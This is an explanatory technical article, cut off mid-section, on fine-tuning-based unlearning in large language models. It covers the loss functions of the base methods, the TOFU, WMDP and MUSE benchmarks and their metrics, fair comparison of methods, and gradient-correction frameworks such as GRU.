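# General frameworks for improving fine-tuning-based unlearning in large language models

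## What fine-tuning-based unlearning does and what a framework can add

Unlearning changes a trained large language model (LLM) so that it no longer produces some chosen part of what it learned but keeps its other abilities. Most methods do this by fine-tuning the model briefly on a small dataset, with a loss function designed for unlearning. This takes little compute, but it often damages other abilities, and the chosen content may remain in the network and only become harder to elicit. Researchers have therefore proposed components that can be added to an existing unlearning method to limit the damage or make the forgetting last.

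### Why remove data from a trained model

Language models memorise parts of their training text, some of it private. *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Jang, Yoon and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Iruda, a chatbot that became the subject of a lawsuit in 2021 after it output real people's home addresses and bank account numbers. *SoK*, a survey of the field (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), explains that Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people demand the erasure of their personal data, for instance once they withdraw consent. Copyright holders have a similar interest, and The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for using its articles in training. Unlearning can also make models safer, and *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) applies it to knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a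 cyberattack.

What counts as successful unlearning depends on its purpose. Someone who invokes data protection law may need assurance that no trace of the data remains in the network. Ren, Xing and colleagues suggest that for hazardous knowledge, it may be enough that the model's outputs no longer contain it.

### Retraining as the reference

The cleanest remedy is to delete the data and retrain the model from scratch. Because the retrained model was not trained on that data, researchers use it as the standard that an unlearned model should match as closely as possible in its behavior, both on the deleted data and elsewhere. Few developers could afford to do this. Training an LLM is very expensive, and deletion requests arrive over time, so each one would require a new training run, as Jang and colleagues point out. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) sets a much tighter limit on the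 computation used for unlearning, which may grow only in proportion to the size of the forget set (the data whose influence the method should remove).

TOFU, a benchmark of questions about 200 invented authors, keeps retraining practical by working on a small scale. The model learns about the authors in a short fine-tuning run, and researchers can repeat that run without some of the authors to obtain a true reference model. They can't do this for hazardous knowledge, because the model learned it during pretraining from many scattered documents. The usual target is instead a benchmark score. On WMDP, which consists of multiple-choice questions with four options, a model without the knowledge should get about 25% right, the rate of random guessing.

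### The objective

Fine-tuning approximates the retrained model by minimising a loss with two parts:

$$L(\theta) = L_f(\theta) + \lambda L_r(\theta)$$

$\theta$ stands for the model's weights. The forget loss $L_f$ falls as the model stops producing the forget set. The retain loss $L_r$ is low as long as the model behaves as before on the retain set, a sample of data that unlearning should not affect, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of $L_r$. Most researchers use the ordinary training loss on the retain set as $L_r$. The common alternative is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original and new models' next-token predictions, which measures how far apart the two probability distributions are.

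Papers differ on which text belongs in the retain set. Maini and colleagues expect text close in meaning to the forget set to work well, since in their experiments unlearning did the most damage on questions about the other invented authors and only slight damage on general world facts. But *The WMDP Benchmark* reports that its method worked better when the retain text differed clearly from the forget text, because similar text can teach the unwanted knowledge back. It therefore uses general Wikipedia articles. Both may be right for their own case, since facts about one invented author reveal nothing about another, whereas two virology papers share much of their content.

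Increasing the retain loss weight $\lambda$ can improve forgetting as well as preservation. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) raised the weight from 0 to 2 on a TOFU task and found that forgetting improved along with utility, the model's performance on everything outside the forget set. Between 2 and 5, utility kept rising but forgetting got worse. They conjecture that the retain loss preserves sentence patterns, so the model gives fluent answers with wrong facts, much as a retrained model would.

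### Five base methods

The methods differ mainly in the forget loss. Five methods from 2022 to 2024 recur throughout the literature and are the source of today's baselines. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) includes all five in a shared code library for comparing methods, and *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) still lists one of the five, RMU, among the most widely used.

In the formulas below, $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is its answer, and $p_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability the model assigns to the whole answer, which is the product of its token probabilities. The subscript 0 marks the model before unlearning. $E_f$ and $E_r$ are averages over the forget set and the retain set.

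**Gradient ascent (GA)** turns ordinary training around. Training raises the log-probability of the text; GA lowers it:

$$L_{GA} = E_f \log p_\theta(y|x)$$

Jang and colleagues brought the method to language models, using it to unlearn 200-token passages in models of up to 2.7 billion parameters. A few updates protected the passages from extraction, with little or no loss of general ability in the larger models. They also found that unlearning many passages at once harmed the model more than unlearning the same passages in successive chunks.

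**Gradient difference (GradDiff)**, which some papers abbreviate to GD, adds ordinary training on the retain set:

$$L_{GradDiff} = E_f \log p_\theta(y|x) - \lambda E_r \log p_\theta(y|x)$$

Maini and colleagues draw one random retain example for each forget example, which keeps the computation within their limit. The usual choice is $\lambda = 1$. *GRU* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the ascent term then tends to dominate the updates, so the retain term protects less than one might expect.

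**Negative preference optimization (NPO)** comes from direct preference optimization, a method that trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Zhang and colleagues treat each answer in the forget set as a rejected one and drop the preferred half:

$$L_{NPO} = \frac{2}{\beta} E_f \log\left(1 + \left(\frac{p_\theta(y|x)}{p_0(y|x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

The constant $\beta > 0$ controls how early the method starts to weaken its updates. This loss cannot fall below zero, whereas the GA loss has no lower limit.

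**IDK** trains the model to answer questions about the forget set with a refusal:

$$L_{IDK} = -E_f \log p_\theta(y_{idk}|x) - \lambda E_r \log p_\theta(y|x)$$

Maini and colleagues use about a hundred variants of "I do not know the answer" for $y_{idk}$. Both terms are ordinary training losses, and neither directly lowers the probability of the old answer. The method can also make the model refuse too broadly. Zhang and colleagues observed refusals even to commonsense questions.

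**Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU)** leaves the output probabilities aside and works on the vectors that pass between the layers of the network. With $h(x)$ as the vector at a chosen layer, *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) gives the loss as

$$L_{RMU} = E_f \|h_\theta(x) - c\,u\|^2 + \lambda E_r \|h_\theta(x) - h_0(x)\|^2$$

where $u$ is a random vector of length 1, fixed in advance, and $c$ a positive scale. The first term draws every forget-set text towards the same meaningless point, and the second holds retain-set text where it was. An early version of *The WMDP Benchmark* used a more deliberate direction, the difference between the vectors for "You are a novice at" and "You are an expert at" a hazardous topic. That version computed its loss at a single layer and updated only that layer and the two before it. It brought the biology score of Zephyr-7B, an open model, from 65.5%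 down to 29.3%, while general knowledge slipped only from 58.5% to 57.0%.

In *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) argue theoretically that a random target works because it lowers the model's confidence in each next token, which leads to wrong or nonsensical answers. They also found RMU less effective at middle and later layers, so the choice of layer also needs tuning.

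The first three methods are ascent-based, since each lowers the probability of the forget set's own text. IDK and RMU are suppression-based. They replace the old behaviour with a refusal (IDK) or a meaningless internal state (RMU), and are not intended to undo what training put there. The two groups differ more in intention than in proven effect. *A General Framework to Enhance Fine-tuning-based LLM Unlearning* (Ren, Dai and colleagues, 2025) argues from experiments on TOFU that ascent-trained models also end up recognising the forget set and suppressing their answers to it.

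### Why GA runs away and NPO slows down

Ordinary training slows to a natural end because the updates shrink as the model's predictions approach the data. Under gradient ascent (GA), the updates grow as the model forgets. Zhang and colleagues show this with a simple classifier, where the update for the true label is proportional to $1 - p$, with $p$ the probability of that label. As the classifier forgets the label and $p$ falls from 0.9 to 0.01, this factor rises from 0.1 to 0.99. GA therefore makes its largest updates when almost nothing remains to forget, and it continues to make them for as long as training lasts.

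NPO uses the same gradient but multiplies it by a weight. Let $r$ be the ratio of the answer's new probability to its old one. Differentiating the NPO loss gives, for each example, the GA gradient times

$$\frac{2r^{\beta}}{1 + r^{\beta}}$$

At the start $r = 1$ and the weight is 1, so the first step is the same as under GA. After that the weight falls. With $\beta = 0.1$:

| Ratio r of new to old probability | $r^{0.1}$ | Weight under NPO | Weight under GA |
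|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $10^{-5}$ | 0.32 | 0.48 | 1 |
| $10^{-10}$ | 0.10 | 0.18 | 1 |
| $10^{-20}$ | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1 |

Because the ratio $r$ refers to the whole answer, it can reach $10^{-10}$ without an extreme fall in any token's probability. In an answer of 50 tokens, this happens when each token's probability falls to about 63% of its old value. The same fall per token in an answer of 100 tokens gives $10^{-20}$, so NPO's updates weaken much sooner on long texts than on short ones.

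The effect adds up over many steps. Suppose, for simplicity, that each step at full weight lowers the natural logarithm of the answer's probability by 1. After 1,000 steps, GA has lowered it by 1,000 and NPO by about 53. After 10,000 steps, the figures are 10,000 and about 76. Zhang and colleagues prove a similar result for logistic regression, under suitable conditions on the data. With GA, the distance from the starting weights grows in proportion to the number of steps, while with NPO it grows only in proportion to the logarithm of that number. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the weight stays near 1 for longer and NPO approaches GA.

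No such proof exists for an LLM, but their experiments fit the pattern. When they had a 7-billion-parameter model forget 1% of the TOFU authors, GA came closest to the retrained model at the sixth update, then moved sharply away from it. With larger forget sets, more GA training ended in collapse (gibberish and a loss of general ability), while NPO plateaued. This also helps to explain why Jang and colleagues got good results with only a few updates. One could stop GA early, but Zhang and colleagues found that the right moment varied from case to case without a recognisable pattern.

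Wang and colleagues warn that NPO can leave content insufficiently forgotten because it pushes the model to forget less strongly than GA does. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025), which compares the effects of the two methods' gradients, also finds that GA is better at removing the targeted data. The model still drifts under NPO, though slowly. NPO improved the balance between forgetting and utility but left considerable room for other components to improve it further.

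### What counts as an enhancement framework

An enhancement framework is a component or training rule that passes one test: one can swap the base loss for another, and the added component stays the same. A simple example is Unlearning with Control, which Wang and colleagues describe in their review of earlier work. It waits until unlearning is over and then mixes the weights from before and after:

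$$\theta = \alpha\,\theta_{unlearned} + (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_0$$

This formula is the same whether GA or NPO produced the unlearned weights, though the choice greatly affects the outcome. Wang and colleagues object that the mixing restores utility only by weakening forgetting. Their method, GRU, corrects the gradient of any base loss during training. GRUN, the framework of Ren, Dai and colleagues, adds a trained module to the network and works with all five base methods.

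A new loss does not count as a framework. NPO replaces GA, so it is a base method, however much it improves on GA. Adaptive RMU is not a framework either. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes it as RMU with a scale that varies with the length of each text's original vector, and without RMU's random target there would be nothing to scale.

Some papers contain both kinds of contribution. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) proposes IHL, a loss that replaces the GA loss, and FILA, a way to choose the starting values of LoRA adapters (small trainable matrices attached to a frozen network). FILA passes the test, since the paper combines it with GradDiff as well as with IHL. But a component that fits several base methods may not help all of them. FILA made unlearning with IHL much more efficient, but utility still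 collapsed with GradDiff because the ascent term was unchanged.

The retain loss would also pass the test if we applied it literally, since it can be added to any forget loss. But the retain loss is now so common that it is part of the standard objective, so a framework has to show a gain over a base method that already includes it.

Filters that act only at inference, when the model answers a prompt, are a separate family of methods. Some place an instruction or examples before the user's prompt, while others detect a sensitive question and obscure the reply. The model's weights don't change, so anyone with a copy of the model can run it without the filter. Dorna and colleagues add that such filters scale poorly as the list of things to forget grows. A gate (a small trained function that sets how strongly an edit applies) is similar in that it acts on each prompt and can leave the original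 weights unchanged. It still counts as a framework here because it learns its edit through fine-tuning with a replaceable unlearning loss.

The frameworks in the literature address four different troubles, and a single run of a base method can show several of them together.

| Observed trouble | Component meant for it |
|---|---|
| The retain loss rises while the model forgets | Gradient correction |
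| Too much of the network changes | Weight selection |
| Answers to unrelated prompts change | Gate |
| Forgotten content returns after further training or compression | Smoothing or invariance |

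## Running and measuring the base method first

How well a base method works depends on the model, the forget set and the settings, and careful tuning can fix some of its faults. Before adding a framework, a researcher should run the base method alone, at its best settings, and measure what is still wrong. Otherwise, a gain credited to the framework may only reflect better tuning.

### The procedure

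1. Fix the forget set and the retain set, and keep part of the retain data out of training for the final test. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, set aside 400 retain questions, since in practice nobody can train on everything a model should keep.
2. Obtain the original model and, where possible, a retain-only model, which had the same training without the forget set. Dorna and colleagues have released such models for TOFU, and *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) takes its reference models from them.
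3. Score both models before unlearning starts, to have a starting point and a target.
4. Tune the base method, including the weight of its retain loss, and select the final settings by a rule chosen in advance.
5. Record forgetting, utility, coherence and cost. Cost includes computing time and memory. With the library from Dorna and colleagues, a TOFU experiment on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters takes about 15 minutes and 20 GB of GPU memory.

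### Three benchmarks

TOFU tests whether a method can remove everything a model learned about a few invented authors. GPT-4 wrote 20 question-answer pairs for each of 200 authors, 4,000 in all, from attributes such as birthplace, genre and parents' professions. The standard splits cover 1%, 5% and 10% of the authors, or 40, 200 and 400 questions. Researchers test what the model should retain with 400 questions about other invented authors, 100 about real authors and 117 about world facts, according to *Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025). TOFU can't show whether a method works on knowledge from pretraining, or whether it can delete one fact about a person and leave the rest. It also supplies the exact forget and retain sets, and Maini and colleagues acknowledge that finding either is a major challenge in practice.

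WMDP tests ordinary released models for hazardous knowledge. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security, each reviewed by at least two experts, according to *TULIP* (2026). The text used for unlearning is separate from the questions and comes from PubMed papers for biology and GitHub passages for computer security. Researchers report accuracy on WMDP, which should fall towards 25%, and on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam in school and university subjects, which should not change. A WMDP score near 25% may mean that the model has lost the knowledge, that it still holds the knowledge but fails to pick the right letter, or that it has collapsed. MMLU reveals a general collapse, but neither test covers the text that the model writes.

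MUSE fine-tunes a model on news articles and books. It separately scores verbatim reproduction, answers to questions about the content, and privacy. The privacy score comes from membership inference attacks, which use the model's confidence to guess whether a text was in its training data. An attack's AUC is the chance that it ranks a random training text above a random unseen one, so random guessing gives 0.5. The privacy score requires unseen texts of exactly the same kind, or a retain-only model for calibration, and a company with a real deletion request will usually have neither. Like TOFU, MUSE relies on knowledge from a recent fine-tuning run, so its results provide little evidence about unlearning pretraining data.

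### What the TOFU scores measure

ROUGE-L recall compares the model's answer with the correct one. It takes the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order, allowing gaps, and divides its length by the length of the correct answer. The score depends on sentence patterns as well as facts. Llama-2-7B scored 0.98 on TOFU's questions after fine-tuning, but it had already scored 0.36 before any training on TOFU, so zero is the wrong target for an unlearned model.

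Answer probability measures how likely the model is to produce a given answer, even if it writes something else. To make long and short answers comparable, Maini and colleagues use $p_\theta(y|x)^{1/|y|}$, where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer. For real authors and world facts, they instead divide the probability of the correct answer by the summed probability of all the answer options.

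A model may know a fact but have lost the exact wording from training. The truth ratio allows for this by comparing a paraphrase $\tilde{y}$ of the correct answer with five false answers $\hat{y}_i$ in the same style:

$$R = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} p_\theta(\hat{y}_i|x)^{1/|\hat{y}_i|}}{p_\theta(\tilde{y}|x)^{1/|\tilde{y}|}}$$

A low $R$ means that the model favours the truth. If it has no idea, $R$ should be somewhere around 1.

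Forget quality is the p-value from a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test that compares the truth ratios of the unlearned model with those of the retain-only model, over all questions in the forget set. The test measures the largest vertical gap $D$ between the two cumulative distribution curves. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. Zhang and colleagues treat a forget quality above 0.05 as evidence of meaningful forgetting.

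The p-value also depends on the number of questions $n$. When both models answer the same $n$ questions, the formula that Maini and colleagues give reduces to $p = 2e^{-nD^2}$, so the same gap leads to very different scores:

| TOFU split | Questions | Forget quality if D = 0.2 | Largest D that still gives 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 5% | 200 | 0.0007 | 0.14 |
| 10% | 400 | 0.0000002 | 0.10 |

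A method that passes at 1% and fails at 10% may have come equally close to the retain-only model both times. So forget quality can rank methods within a split, but it can't measure how difficulty grows from one split to the next. Still, none of the four methods that Maini and colleagues tested reached the 1% threshold.

Maini and colleagues define model utility as the harmonic mean of nine numbers: ROUGE-L recall, answer probability and a rescaled truth ratio, each measured on the retain set, real authors and world facts. A single low number pulls the harmonic mean down sharply. If eight numbers are 0.8 and the ninth is 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.71 but the harmonic mean is 0.08. Some papers define model utility differently. *TULIP* uses the ordinary average of ROUGE-L recall on the three sets, so its figures are not comparable with the original ones.

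### OpenUnlearning's scores

OpenUnlearning, the library from Dorna and colleagues, adds two measures of how well a model can reproduce an answer. Exact memorization is the share of the answer's tokens that the model predicts correctly when given the true preceding tokens. Extraction strength is 1 minus the smallest fraction of the answer that the model must be given, from the start, to complete the rest word for word. If the first 5 tokens of a 20-token answer are enough, the extraction strength is 1 − 5/20 = 0.75.

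The library's memorization score (Mem) is the harmonic mean of four measures, each first subtracted from 1: exact memorization, extraction strength, the probability of a paraphrased answer, and a version of the truth ratio that runs from 0 to 1. Despite its name, a higher score means more forgetting. The ideal is again the retain-only model's score, which was 0.31 in the tests by Dorna and colleagues. GradDiff scored 0.97, which they interpreted as forgetting too aggressively.

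Mem depends heavily on probabilities, so it can help detect when a model is only withholding an answer. In *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026) added a refusal instruction to any prompt about the forget set. This gave a Mem of only 0.13 on the 1% split, because the instruction left the probability of the true answers largely unchanged.

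The gibberish score is a classifier's estimate of the probability that the model's answers to forget-set questions are clean text. Higher is better, and a score near 0 means the answers are nonsense.

### Testing the metrics themselves

Dorna and colleagues also tested whether such metrics can be trusted. They first trained 60 small models, half with the facts in TOFU's 10% forget set and half without. To make the two halves harder to tell apart, they varied the training data. Some models learned the facts from paraphrased answers or biographies, while some in the other half learned false answers or the lives of celebrities. A metric's faithfulness is the AUC with which it separates the two halves, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

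They then took about 400 unlearned models, excluding any that had lost more than 20% of their utility or that the metric did not count as unlearned. They trained these for one epoch on the forget set and, in a separate test, compressed models to 4-bit precision. A metric lost points on the relearning test if its score rebounded faster in the unlearned models than in a retain-only model given the same extra training. It lost points on the compression test if the supposedly forgotten content reappeared, since compression adds no knowledge.

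| Metric | Faithfulness | Robustness to compression | Robustness to relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorization | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Probability of paraphrased answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Min-K (a membership inference attack) | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.67 |

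Extraction strength did best overall. The truth ratio was best at detecting knowledge, but it often missed knowledge that came back quickly with a little training. ROUGE was mediocre on faithfulness, which is a problem for the many papers that use it as their main evidence of forgetting.

These numbers come from one model with 1 billion parameters and one forget set, but the support for extraction strength is broader. Wang, Han and colleagues had already recommended it after testing, on two other models, whether each metric ranked unlearned models in the same order before and after four kinds of attack. Neither test shows that extraction strength is sufficient alone, and a collapsed model shows why it isn't.

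### How a collapsed model gets a perfect score

One TOFU question is about the favourite genre of Carmen Montenegro, an invented author. The correct answer is the ten-word sentence "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction." Suppose that a retain-only model writes the same sentence but guesses "Romance", and that a collapsed model writes "running running running" in reply to everything. Suppose also, for simplicity, that each word is one token and that the retain-only model would predict "Fiction" after "Historical".

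| Model | ROUGE-L recall | Exact memorization | Extraction strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Retain-only | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Collapsed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The collapsed model scores as having forgotten perfectly on all three metrics. On ROUGE and exact memorization, the retain-only model scores almost the same as the original, even though it never learned the fact. Forget quality may not reveal the collapse either. If the collapsed model gives the true and false answers the same tiny probability, say one in a million, the truth ratio is 1, about what it would be for a model that had never learned the answer. Maini and colleagues warn of this, and one of their unlearned models produced an answer that ended in "running running running".

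This collapse shows up in model utility. The model gives the same reply to questions about world facts, so its ROUGE-L recall there is 0, which makes the harmonic mean 0. But utility includes no questions from the forget set, and a model can write nonsense on those alone. Turani and colleagues found both kinds of failure on the 5% split. GA had a utility of 0.00 at all three model sizes. GradDiff, on the largest model, had a better average of Mem and utility than their own method, but its gibberish score was 0.06 or lower. They saw the same pattern when they re-tested GRUN. A report on a base method therefore needs the gibberish score as well as utility.

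### Comparing methods fairly

Developers usually give a new method more attention than the baselines. Dorna and colleagues gave each of eight methods 27 tuning runs, which for NPO covered three learning rates, three retain loss weights and three values of $\beta$. They selected settings by the harmonic mean of Mem and utility, and avoided any metric that requires a retain-only model because a real user would not have one.

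The ranking still depended on the choice of final score. With Mem and utility alone, GradDiff came first at 0.87 and SimNPO, a variant of NPO that needs no reference model, came sixth at 0.49. When Dorna and colleagues ranked the same models with an added privacy score, based on similarity to the retain-only model, SimNPO rose to first at 0.53 and GradDiff fell to last at 0.009. Anyone who claims an improvement should state the ranking rule before running the comparison.

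Choosing a checkpoint raises a similar problem. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) and *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter* (2024) both report the epoch with the highest forget quality. This treats all methods alike, but it relies on a retain-only model and may pick a brief peak. Maini and colleagues saw such a peak with GradDiff, whose utility first plunged as forget quality rose, then recovered as forget quality fell. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* selects by the harmonic mean of utility and forget quality, which rules out settings that score well on only one, but it also needs the retain-only model.

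Random variation between runs also matters, especially on the smallest forget set, which has only 40 questions. *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter* averages results over three random seeds. Maini and colleagues compared retain-only models with one another on questions that none of them had trained on, and got p-values from 0.77 to 0.99. A difference between forget qualities of 0.8 and 0.95 may therefore be due to chance.

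Even after equal tuning, one method may forget more while another keeps more utility. Averaging the two scores hides this conflict, because the average depends on how the metrics are scaled. It is clearer to bring the methods to the same utility and then compare how much each has forgotten.

### Matching utility by mixing weights

Unlearning with Control, by Wang, Han and colleagues, does this with the weight mixing described earlier, where $\alpha$ is the share of the unlearned weights in the mixture. The procedure searches for the largest $\alpha$ that preserves a chosen fraction $\tau$ of the original extraction strength on the retain set. Wang, Han and colleagues considered matching the methods by tuning instead, but found that small changes in settings had large and uneven effects and that each attempt required a new unlearning run. Mixing changed the scores smoothly and required only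 new evaluations.

Take the 5% split of TOFU with Llama-2-7B. The original model's extraction strength on the retain set is 0.828, and with $\tau = 0.9$ the mixed model has to keep at least 0.745. A binary search halves the range of possible values at each step. With invented retain scores, it might go like this:

| $\alpha$ | Retain score | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | High enough, so try a larger $\alpha$ |
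| 0.75 | 0.61 | Too low, so try a smaller one |
| 0.625 | 0.72 | Too low, so try a smaller one |
| 0.5625 | 0.76 | High enough, so keep this value |

A weight that was 0.20 before unlearning and 0.12 afterwards becomes 0.5625 × 0.12 + 0.4375 × 0.20 = 0.155. The search mixes every weight in the network this way and measures extraction strength on the forget set only at the end.

The actual results for Llama-2-7B after mixing were as follows. Lower numbers mean more forgetting.

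| Method | 1% split | 5% split | 10% split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| GA | 0.13 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| GradDiff | 0.03 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| NPO | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.37 |
| IDK | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| RMU | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.75 |

Before mixing, GA scored near zero on both the forget and retain sets. On the 5% split, restoring its retain score brought back almost all of the forgotten text, raising the forget set score from near zero to 0.70. At similar utility, NPO forgot far more than GA, although it had looked weaker. GradDiff, often dismissed as a weak baseline, did better than NPO on two of the three splits after Wang, Han and colleagues tuned its retain loss weight to 2.

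The retain scores behind this table only roughly match the target of 0.745, ranging from 0.70 to 0.79, so small differences between methods mean little. Dorna and colleagues also object that the procedure uses extraction strength to measure both forgetting and utility, and therefore misses excessive forgetting and nonsense on the forget set. A researcher can partly address this objection by running the gibberish classifier on the mixed model and testing its general abilities separately.

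Mixing in some of the original weights can also repair a damaged model, which can then be released without further training. How well this works depends on the damage. In the GA example above, the repaired model is usable but has hardly forgotten anything. After GradDiff on the 10% split, the repaired model retains most of the forgetting.

Mixing takes so little compute that it makes a good control for any enhancement framework. A framework might raise NPO's utility but leave more of the forget set intact. Mixing some of the original weights into plain NPO would do the same, so the framework has improved on NPO only if it forgets more than the mixed NPO model at the same utility.

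### Are the benchmarks themselves good enough?

Thaker and colleagues called LLM unlearning benchmarks "weak measures of progress" in the title of a 2024 position paper. Dorna and colleagues draw on that paper when they list the limits of their own library. They say the benchmarks may not reflect how models learn and forget in real use, and that the strict division into a forget set and a retain set needs scrutiny. A real prompt can belong to both sets, for example if a user asks about a forgotten author and a remembered one in the same sentence.

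Later work addresses parts of this criticism. *SEPS* (2025) trains on prompts that contain both a forget question and a retain question. In one variant, the model learns to spread its probability evenly over all tokens for the forget part and to match the original model on the rest, whichever question comes first. *PISTOL* uses connected facts, such as contracts between companies, so researchers can see how links between entities affect unlearning.

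TOFU has also changed. Its original tests reuse the training questions, so a method could pass by suppressing one wording. Dorna and colleagues cite a study in which simple paraphrasing raised the scores of supposedly unlearned models as much as tenfold. Their version of TOFU tests paraphrased questions and replaces the Phi-1.5 and Llama-2 starting models with newer Llama models. Turani and colleagues added Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5.

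The main weakness remains, since most of these benchmarks still insert the knowledge through a short fine-tuning run before a method tries to remove it. Dorna and colleagues call for more realistic tests that keep as much control. Research in 2026 still relies on TOFU, sometimes under harder conditions, such as a series of deletion requests with the model scored only after the last one.

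## Correcting the gradient so that forgetting does less harm

Forgetting damages other abilities when a training step that lowers the forget loss also raises the retain loss. Gradient correction compares the two effects at every step and alters the step if they conflict. It works with any base method that trains by gradient descent.

### Measuring the conflict

Let $g_f$ be the gradient of the base method's loss and $g_r$ the gradient of the retain loss at the same weights. Plain gradient descent changes the weights by $-\eta g_f$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If the step is small, the retain loss changes by about

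$$-\eta\, g_f \cdot g_r$$

A negative inner product therefore means that the retain loss rises, and this is what the term gradient conflict refers to. The cosine of the angle between the gradients measures how strong the conflict is:

$$\cos\varphi = \frac{g_f \cdot g_r}{\|g_f\|\,\|g_r\|}$$

It is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are exactly opposed.

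Wang and colleagues tracked the cosine during the first 30 or so steps of unlearning on the 5% split of TOFU. It dropped sharply under both GA and NPO once unlearning began, and the retain loss rose. The rise was much larger under GA, where the plotted axis runs up to 4, than under NPO, where it runs up to 0.8. Adding a correction directly tests whether the conflict caused this rise, which the correlation alone doesn't prove.

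To check for conflict in one's own run:

1. Set aside a batch of forget data and a larger batch of retain data.
2. Every few steps, compute both gradients at the current weights without updating the model.
3. Record the cosine, for the whole network and for each layer, along with the retain loss on data held out from training.
4. Compute the cosine between the gradients of two different retain batches. If it is low, the retain gradient is too noisy to serve as a guide, and the batches should be larger.

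If the base method already includes a retain loss, it helps to measure the cosine first with the gradient of the forget term alone, to see the underlying conflict, and then with the gradient of the whole loss, to see how much of that conflict remains despite the retain term.

In *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026) measured an average cosine of −0.40 between the forgetting and retention gradients during 100 steps of GradDiff on the cybersecurity part of WMDP. Two random directions in a network with billions of weights are almost perpendicular, so even a cosine of −0.1 would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

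### GRU's correction

GRU stands for gradient rectified unlearning. It replaces $g_f$ with the nearest gradient $g$ that does not conflict with $g_r$:

$$\min_g \tfrac{1}{2}\|g - g_f\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad g \cdot g_r \ge 0$$

To solve this, Wang and colleagues add the constraint to the objective with a multiplier $\kappa \ge 0$, which gives $\frac{1}{2}\|g - g_f\|^2 - \kappa\, g \cdot g_r$. Setting the derivative with respect to $g$ to zero yields $g = g_f + \kappa g_r$. If $g_f$ already satisfies the constraint, $\kappa$ is 0 and nothing changes. Otherwise $\kappa$ has to be just large enough to bring the inner product up to 0. Both cases fit into one formula:

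$$g = g_f + \frac{\max(-g_f \cdot g_r,\ 0)}{\|g_r\|^2}\, g_r$$

For example, a model with two weights might have $g_f = (-2, 1)$ and $g_r = (1, 1)$. Their inner product is −2 + 1 = −1, so the gradients conflict. The squared length of $g_r$ is 2, so $\kappa = 0.5$. The corrected gradient is (−2, 1) + 0.5 × (1, 1) = (−1.5, 1.5), and its inner product with $g_r$ is 0.

With a learning rate of 0.1, the original step would have lowered the forget loss by about 0.50 and raised the retain loss by about 0.10. The corrected step lowers the forget loss by 0.45, a tenth less, and to a first approximation does not change the retain loss. In general, the fraction of forgetting that remains is $1 - \cos^2\varphi$, which is 84% at a cosine of −0.4 but only 36% at −0.8.

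Adding $\kappa g_r$ to the GA gradient has the same effect as adding a retain loss with weight $\lambda = \kappa$. GA with GRU is therefore GradDiff with a retain weight that the algorithm recalculates at every step and sets to 0 when there is no conflict. It is most naturally compared with GradDiff using a well-chosen fixed weight, since plain GA uses no retain data.

In practice, small batches give a noisy estimate of $g_r$, so GRU uses a moving average:

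$$\bar{g}_t = (1 - \gamma)\,\bar{g}_{t-1} + \gamma\, g_{r,t}$$

With a small $\gamma$, the average covers many batches and is less noisy, but some of its gradients were computed at earlier weights and may be out of date. At 0.99, the value Wang and colleagues used on WMDP, the average is almost identical to the latest batch's gradient. Starting the average at zero does no harm because the correction depends only on the average's direction.

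The full algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Draw a batch from the forget set and a batch from the retain set.
2. Compute $g_f$ on the first and $g_r$ on the second.
3. Update the moving average $\bar{g}$.
4. If $g_f \cdot \bar{g} < 0$, apply the correction with $\bar{g}$ in place of $g_r$. Otherwise keep $g_f$.
5. If the result is longer than a threshold $\tau$, scale it down to length $\tau$.
6. Update the weights.

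Step 5 uses clipping because the approximation behind the correction holds only for small steps. The constraint predates LLM unlearning. Wang and colleagues trace it to Gradient Episodic Memory, a 2017 method that stops a model from forgetting earlier tasks as it learns new ones.

### What the theorems guarantee

Wang and colleagues prove one theorem about forgetting and one about retention. Both assume that the loss is smooth, meaning its gradient changes by at most $M$ times the distance moved.

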